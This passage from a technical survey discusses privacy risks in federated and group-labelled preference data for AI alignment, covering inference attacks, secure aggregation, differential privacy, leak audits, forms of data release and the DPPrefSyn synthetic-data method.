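The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) describes another attack, source inference, in which an attacker works out which client supplied some data. If each client is a demographic group, this also reveals the group. *IntraShuffler* (2026) found that an attacker could link one client's updates across rounds and infer broad traits of its data, even after clients added noise and a shuffler removed their identities. Clients that had chosen weaker privacy were easier to trace.

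Attacks don't always succeed. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Prompt Tuning under Data Heterogeneity* (2026) trained image classifiers with privacy noise, and a membership attack that used only the updates did no better than chance. Most of these experiments use images, and it is unclear how well the attacks would work on preference data.

The methods for preference data send the server more than ordinary updates, and few of their developers have tested what this reveals.

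| Method | What a client sends | Differential privacy | Attack tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedBis | Selector weights | No | No |
| FedBiscuit | Selector weights, error on every selector | No | No |
| FedRLHF | Model update | Left for future work | No |
| PluralLLM | Predictor weights | No | No |
| FedGD | Reward model weights, best-fitting group | No | No |
| Koo and colleagues' method | Model weights, summary of the owner's taste | No | No |
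| APPA | Score for every answer | No | No |
| MoR | Router update, scores on request | No | Yes |

(For FedBis, FedBiscuit, FedRLHF and FedGD, the entries describe the main text of each paper.)

Several methods infer people's preferences as part of their normal operation. On simulated clients, FedGD's server identified all four groups exactly without asking anyone a question. Koo and colleagues' preference summaries take up only 256 bytes, but they are designed to separate people with different preferences, and they are also sent to other clients. If preferences correlate closely with religion or politics, either method could expose an attribute that an annotator declined to state.

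APPA's scores can reveal a group's opinion. For a question with two options, one of its scoring rules returns 1 minus the distance between the chatbot's predicted share and the group's actual share. If the chatbot predicts that 0% of the group prefers A, a group in which 70% prefer A returns a score of 0.30, which reveals the 70%. This may be harmless for a country, but not for a group of eight people.

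MoR is the exception in the last column. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Replacing Parameters with Preferences*, designed it for models that answer questions about images. Each client keeps its own reward model, and a shared router selects which client should score an answer. Their membership attack did little better than chance, and attempts to reconstruct images from the router's updates worked poorly. But the router is trained to predict which client each comparison came from. If the clients were demographic groups, the server could use the router to guess a person's group from their prompts, a risk that neither attack measures.

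### Secure aggregation and noise

Secure aggregation lets a server learn the sum of the clients' numbers without seeing any of them. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number. One client adds it to its own number, and the other subtracts it. Suppose the three groups want to combine their scores for answer Y, and the secret numbers are 5 for groups 1 and 2, 2 for groups 1 and 3, and 7 for groups 2 and 3.

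| | True score | What the server receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 + 5 + 2 = 7.85 |
| Group 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 − 5 + 7 = 2.80 |
| Group 3 | 0.55 | 0.55 − 2 − 7 = −8.45 |
| Sum | 2.20 | 2.20 |

The secret numbers cancel, so the server gets the exact average of 0.73. Real systems use far larger random numbers and can recover when a client drops out. The same method works for model updates, one weight at a time.

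This protection conflicts with fair aggregation. Scores of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.70 also add up to 2.20, so the server can't determine from the total whether every group is reasonably satisfied or one is much less satisfied than the others. It therefore can't find the lowest score or update each group's history. FedBiscuit and FedGD have a similar problem because their servers need each client's cluster assignment.

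APPA could avoid most of this conflict with a change that Srewa and colleagues don't propose. Each group could keep its own history and calculate exp((1 − h) / 0.1) itself. One secure sum would give the total needed for the weights, and a second would add up exp(α × score) to give the reward. The fairness index needs only the sums of the scores and of their squares. This would depend on the groups reporting truthfully, however. If group 2 falsely reported a history score of 0, its weight would jump from 16% to more than 99%.

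Secure aggregation also reveals the sum. With three clients, a server that colludes with two of them can work out the third's value. *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) cites research on inferring a particular client's properties despite secure aggregation. As with encrypted measurement between two parties, a formal privacy guarantee requires adding noise to the total.

Combining the two methods greatly reduces the noise required. In a round with 1,000 clients, hiding each update separately would require every client to add as much noise as DP-SGD adds to the whole sum. The total would then contain about 32 times as much noise as a trusted holder would add. If the server sees only the sum, each client can add about 1/32 as much noise, and the total matches what a trusted holder would add. Clients who secretly leave out their share of the noise weaken the protection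 for everyone else.

Adding noise to protect privacy requires many clients per round. FedGD used 5 clients per round, and FedBis used 5 or 10. With 5 clients, the same total noise would distort the average update 200 times as much as with 1,000.

Hiding a client's whole contribution gives user-level privacy when each client is one person, but if each client is a group, it would hide the group's opinion, which the developer is trying to learn. The organisation that holds a group's data should instead protect each member. It makes sense to add the noise once, before scoring begins. In the invented study, the small group could add noise to its 70% at a total ε of 1, which would introduce about 0.35 points of extra error, and then score any number of answers against the noisy figure without further privacy loss.

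Secure sums can also measure a small group's preferences without revealing who belongs to it. Each annotator's phone prepares two numbers for every group, one for membership and one for a choice of A. It fills in the numbers for the annotator's own group, enters zeros for the others, and masks all of them. The server computes totals showing that the small group has about 1,000 members and that about 700 chose A. With noise at a total ε of 1, the standard error would be about 1.5 points, the same as with a trusted holder.

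## Testing for leaks and releasing the data

Once a developer publishes a dataset, a table of results or a trained model, outsiders can attack it for years. In an audit, the developer tests for leaks before publishing. The developer specifies an attacker, works out how well that attacker could guess annotators' private information without the release, runs the attack, breaks the results down by group and decides whether to publish.

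### The attacker and the baseline

The description of the attacker should cover what they know about the target, how much data they have on similar people, and what the release gives them. For example, a colleague who knows an annotator's age and country might try to infer the annotator's religion from the published choices.

Suppose this attacker guesses religion correctly 80% of the time. If someone who had never seen the release could guess correctly 78% of the time from age, country and national statistics, the release adds only two points. That difference could be due to chance, because with 1,000 test cases the 80% has a standard error of 1.3 points.

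Imputation is the statistical term for filling in a missing fact from general patterns. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, argue that an attack reveals a leak only if it does better than imputation by someone without access to the model. In three of their first four tests, three of the attacks did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

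For a harder test, they trained a neural network on 50,000 Texas hospital records to predict surgical procedures. The attacker knew every model input except ethnicity for 10,000 of these patients, and had to pick the 100 most likely to be Hispanic. About 28% of patients were Hispanic. The table shows how many of the 100 picks were correct, by the number of other patients' complete records the attacker had.

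| Access to the model | 5,000 other records | 500 | 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (imputation only) | 62 | 39 | 24 |
| Can send it queries | 60 | 42 | 33 |
| Can read its weights | 64 | 51 | 50 |

The model was almost useless to an attacker who already had 5,000 records. An attacker with only 50 records doubled the number of correct picks by reading the model's weights. Sending queries helped much less, usually by no more than the margin of error.

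The model's weights revealed patterns in the population rather than facts about particular patients. When Jayaraman and Evans removed the roughly 39 most exposed Hispanic patients from the training data and retrained the model, about 23 of them were still exposed. Training with differential privacy at ε = 1 made no clear difference, because it hides whether any one person's record was in the training data, and the attack's guesses about patients didn't depend on that.

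An audit needs two comparisons. The first compares attacks made with and without the released data, to measure what an attacker learns from the release. The second compares attacks on people in the data with attacks on similar people outside it, to measure what an annotator risks by taking part. The second comparison isn't enough on its own, because publication can also harm members of a religious minority who never took part.

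Researchers disagree about how strong the baseline should be. Francis and Wagner (*Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, 2025) argue that it should be the best predictor anyone can build from the original data with only the target removed. If 98% of construction workers are men, guessing "male" for a construction worker reveals nothing personal, but a baseline that ignored occupation would make the guess look like a serious breach. They also cite an attack on a model that recommends doses of the drug warfarin. The attack appeared to beat a crude baseline by 22%, but it did only 3% better on people in the training data than on people outside it.

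Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025) object in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* that real attackers rarely have data that match a private dataset so closely. They treat imputation from mismatched data as the realistic baseline. A developer should report both baselines, because Francis and Wagner's is better for measuring the harm of taking part, and the mismatched one comes closer to measuring what a real attacker gains.

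### Running the test

To test a dataset, the developer can pick a random fifth of the annotators who stated their religion and hide those answers. The developer then trains two classifiers on the rest, one to predict religion from age, country and choices, and the other from age and country alone. The difference between their success rates on the hidden fifth shows how much the choices reveal about religion beyond age and country. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026), an audit of synthetic data, similarly compares its attack with a predictor trained on separate data from the same population. The developer's test can't include annotators who refused to state their religion, and an attack may work better or worse on them.

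A trained model needs a different test. Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues (2025), in *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy*, designed one that checks whether a model has memorised its training labels. Applied to preference data, it would work like this:

1. For each training comparison, the auditor flips a coin.
2. On heads, the attacker sees the annotator's real label. On tails, the attacker sees a label generated by another model, such as an earlier version of the one under test.
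3. The attacker uses the finished model to guess which kind of label it is.

Blind guessing is right 50% of the time, so the auditor doesn't have to estimate a baseline. Unlike most earlier audits, the test doesn't require the developer to alter the training data. On image and advertising data, it found about as much memorisation as audits that do require this.

The test can also expose a false privacy claim. At ε = 1, ignoring δ, an attacker can be right at most 73% of the time. If an attacker were reliably right 80% of the time, ε would have to be at least ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39, so the software or the proof would contain an error. The test needs realistic substitute labels, because an attacker who can spot the fakes without the model's help will make the leak look larger than it is.

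### Results by group

Overall accuracy can hide a serious leak. In the invented study, someone who guesses that nobody belongs to the small group is right 95% of the time. If an attacker instead names 100 annotators as members and 90 of them are, the attack exposes 90 people but raises overall accuracy only to 95.4%.

The audit should therefore report precision, the share of people the attack names as members who are members (90% here), and recall, the share of all members the attack finds (9%). In more than a quarter of the attacks Francis and Wagner tested, a measure combining the two correctly showed a risk that the usual measure missed.

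Some groups are also much easier to attack than others. Kabir and colleagues showed that an attacker can identify these groups without knowing anybody's true attributes. The attacker queries the model about the same person several times, changing only the sensitive attribute, for example from "married" to "single", and records the model's confidence each time. If the confidence changes a lot within a group, the model has probably learned a strong link between the attribute and the predicted outcome, which makes guesses about that group more reliable.

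The table shows accuracy on the Adult census dataset, both for everyone and for the 10% of people each method targeted based on occupation, type of work, race and sex.

| Method | Everyone | Targeted tenth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack on the model | 71% | 87% |
| Imputation from matching data | 74% | 78% |
| Imputation from mismatched data | 65% | 69% |

The model can expose some people even though it looks safe on average. Imputation from matching data does better than the attack overall, but the attack was 9 points ahead among the people each method targeted. In a hospital dataset, the attack was right about everyone in the most exposed 1%, but the researchers had selected the records to make some groups more exposed than others.

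Groups of any size can be exposed, so the audit should cover every group. As a defence, Kabir and colleagues propose training on records selected so that the link between attribute and outcome is equally weak in every group. This lowered the attack's accuracy on the most exposed group in a census dataset from 74% to 63%. The defence would make little sense for group-labelled preference data, because the developer wants to learn how group membership and preferences are linked.

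### Deciding whether to publish

The developer should set a limit before seeing the results, such as no attack beating the strong baseline by more than five percentage points in any group. Such a limit is hard to check for small groups. With 200 test cases from the small group, a success rate of 80% has a standard error of 2.8 points, so the test could easily miss a real gap of five points. Even if an attack failed on all 31 of PRISM's Muslim participants, its true success rate could plausibly be as high as 9%. Before a public release, the developer should count a result as a failure if the group is too small to tell, because nobody can take the data back afterwards.

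Passing a test means only that these particular attacks failed. Someone may invent a better attack or find a second dataset to link to the first. As Kalemaj and colleagues explain, an audit gives a lower limit on the privacy loss and a formal guarantee gives an upper limit. If an audit shows that ε is at least 0.5 and a proof shows it is at most 4, the true value is between those values.

The guarantee covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but it protects only the unit it is defined for, and only if the software works correctly. It also doesn't cover population patterns like those in the hospital experiment.

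### Forms of release

| Release | What researchers can still do | What stays exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full records under replacement IDs | Almost anything, including testing new groupings | Rare profiles, free text, patterns of choices |
| Coarser attributes | Compare broad groups, train reward models | Free text and patterns of choices |
| Controlled access | Almost anything, if approved | Individual records to approved researchers, and details in the results they publish |
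| Group totals only | See each group's preferences on chosen questions | Individuals, if the totals are exact; the group's opinion in any case |
| Trained model only | Score new answers | Population patterns, and sometimes whether a comparison was in the training data |
| Private synthetic data | Train and compare models | Population patterns |

PRISM and Community Alignment published individual records under replacement IDs. Coarser demographic attributes would leave fewer annotators with rare profiles, but would not stop anyone from inferring an annotator's group from many choices linked by the same ID. Giving every comparison a new ID would prevent this, since a single choice reveals little. But researchers could then no longer study individual annotators, and an attacker might still link comparisons by writing style.

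Controlled access keeps the most research value while limiting who sees the records. The developer can let approved researchers analyse the data on the developer's computers, and check the results before they are taken out. If the developer collected the data under Article 4a of the EU's AI Act, it can't give outsiders any access. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) asks dataset makers to document whether annotators knew how their data would be shared, whether they can withdraw it later, and whether anyone will track or limit its use. Promises to annotators about sharing, withdrawal and use are much easier to keep under controlled access than after a public download.

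Totals should be separate for each group. Díaz and colleagues warn that merging annotators' answers into a single majority label can erase minority views.

How dangerous exact totals appear can depend heavily on the baseline used for comparison. In 2019 John Abowd, of the US Census Bureau, reported that an attack on the published 2010 census tables had correctly reconstructed the records of 46% of the population and re-identified 17%. Two other researchers then found that assigning attributes at random from national statistics gave similar reconstructions. In 2022 Francis, a critic of the Bureau's analysis, showed that an attacker could predict race better by assuming that everyone belonged to the majority in their census block, as Francis and Wagner recount. The Bureau's revised analysis looked only at people outside their block's majority, and could predict race or ethnicity with 95% precision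 for 0.3% of the population, or nearly a million people.

If the developer releases only a model, it should let outsiders query the model but not download its weights. In the hospital experiment, querying the model revealed little more than imputation alone, and restricting access to the weights also blocks most attacks like PREMIA.

For most group-labelled preference data, it is probably best to publish noisy group totals and allow controlled access to the records. Synthetic comparisons could also be released for researchers who need a public training dataset.

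### Synthetic comparisons with DPPrefSyn

*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* introduces DPPrefSyn, which its developers believe is the first method for generating preference data with differential privacy. It works in three stages:

1. *Find types of preference.* Software converts each prompt and answer into an embedding and subtracts the rejected answer's embedding from the preferred one's. It reduces the result to 20 numbers and sorts the comparisons into five clusters, adding privacy noise to both operations.
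2. *Learn each type.* DP-SGD trains a small reward model for each cluster.
3. *Write new comparisons.* A language model writes five answers to each of thousands of public prompts. For each prompt, the software picks a cluster at random, favouring larger ones, and that cluster's reward model scores the answers. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. If their scores are too close, the software discards the pair.

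With a total privacy budget of ε = 4, clustering and reducing the embeddings each use 0.5, which leaves 3 for the reward models. Each comparison belongs to only one cluster, so training five models uses no more of the budget than training one. Developers can then train any number of models on the synthetic data with no further privacy loss.

The researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on real or synthetic comparisons. GPT-4o then judged Pythia's answers against the preferred answers in the human dataset. The table shows how often Pythia's answers won.

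| Training data | OpenAssistant | Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Reddit summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2% | 12% | 12% |
| Real, ε = 2 | 6% | 37% | 62% |
| Real, no privacy | 8% | 39% | 65% |
| Synthetic, ε = 2 | 11% | 56% | 69% |

Private synthetic data beat even real data used without privacy noise, mainly because a capable chatbot wrote the synthetic answers. When the researchers gave the real-data method answers from the same chatbot, more than half of DPPrefSyn's advantage on OpenAssistant disappeared. The choice of chatbot can also matter far more than the privacy budget. At ε = 4, a larger model, Llama-3-8B, won 60% of the time with answers from one chatbot and 42% with answers from another, compared with 46% with real data. The win rates are therefore a poor measure of how well the synthetic data preserve annotators' preferences.

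The membership test is similarly hard to interpret. An attack on models trained with synthetic data did no better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.51), but it also failed when the researchers added no privacy noise. The models were never trained on the real comparisons, so the test couldn't show whether the noise protected anyone.

The formal guarantee protects each comparison separately, so it is weaker for an annotator who made many. At ε = 2, an annotator with 67 comparisons could have a total ε of up to 134. The researchers also set δ to one divided by the number of comparisons. A method that published one real comparison at random would satisfy that condition, so a developer should choose a much smaller δ.

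DPPrefSyn could also erase a minority's preferences. To limit the privacy loss, it discards any cluster with less than 1/(K + 4) of the comparisons, where K is the number of clusters. With five clusters, the cut-off is about 11%, so the software would discard the invented study's small group if it formed its own cluster. If the group ended up inside a larger cluster, the majority would outvote it. Keeping a cluster with 5% of the comparisons would require at least 16 clusters, and the reward model for such a small cluster would be less accurate.

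Nobody has tested DPPrefSyn on real demographic groups. The researchers simulated annotators who wanted answers suited to either schoolchildren or PhD students. The two clusters matched these preferences 93% and 96% of the time, but this test added no privacy noise. The synthetic comparisons also have no demographic labels, so nobody can use them to find out what Muslims or older people prefer.

### Separate models for minorities

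A developer could generate synthetic data separately for each group and label each set with its group. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nearly 490,000 American census survey records covering Black and white men and women. White people outnumbered Black people by about ten to one.

They generated synthetic records from either one model of everyone or a separate model for each group, then trained classifiers on the records to predict income. The table shows how many AUROC points, out of 100, these classifiers scored below ones trained on real data. The results are for AIM, the most accurate of the private generators tested.

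| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ε = 1, one model | 1.20 | 1.56 | 2.04 | 1.91 |
| ε = 1, separate models | 1.36 | 1.56 | 2.55 | 2.71 |
| ε = 10, one model | 0.77 | 1.05 | 1.37 | 1.27 |
| ε = 10, separate models | 0.62 | 0.77 | 1.21 | 0.75 |

At ε = 10, separate models helped every group. At ε = 1, they made the results worse for Black people and hardly changed them for white people. Separate models can learn patterns specific to a minority that a single model can miss, but privacy noise does more damage to the smaller groups' models.

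Even without privacy noise, AIM's single model reproduced Black people's records much less accurately than white people's, so noise isn't the only cause of the difference between groups. With the two other generators, separate models also tended to give Black people worse results at weaker privacy settings.

Each of the two Black groups had roughly 20,000 people, about twenty times as many as the small group in the invented study. The loss from separate models at ε = 1 would probably be much larger for that small group. The data were tables of census answers, so the size of the effect may differ for text. A developer planning to release synthetic preferences should try both approaches and check each group's results against real comparisons held back for testing.
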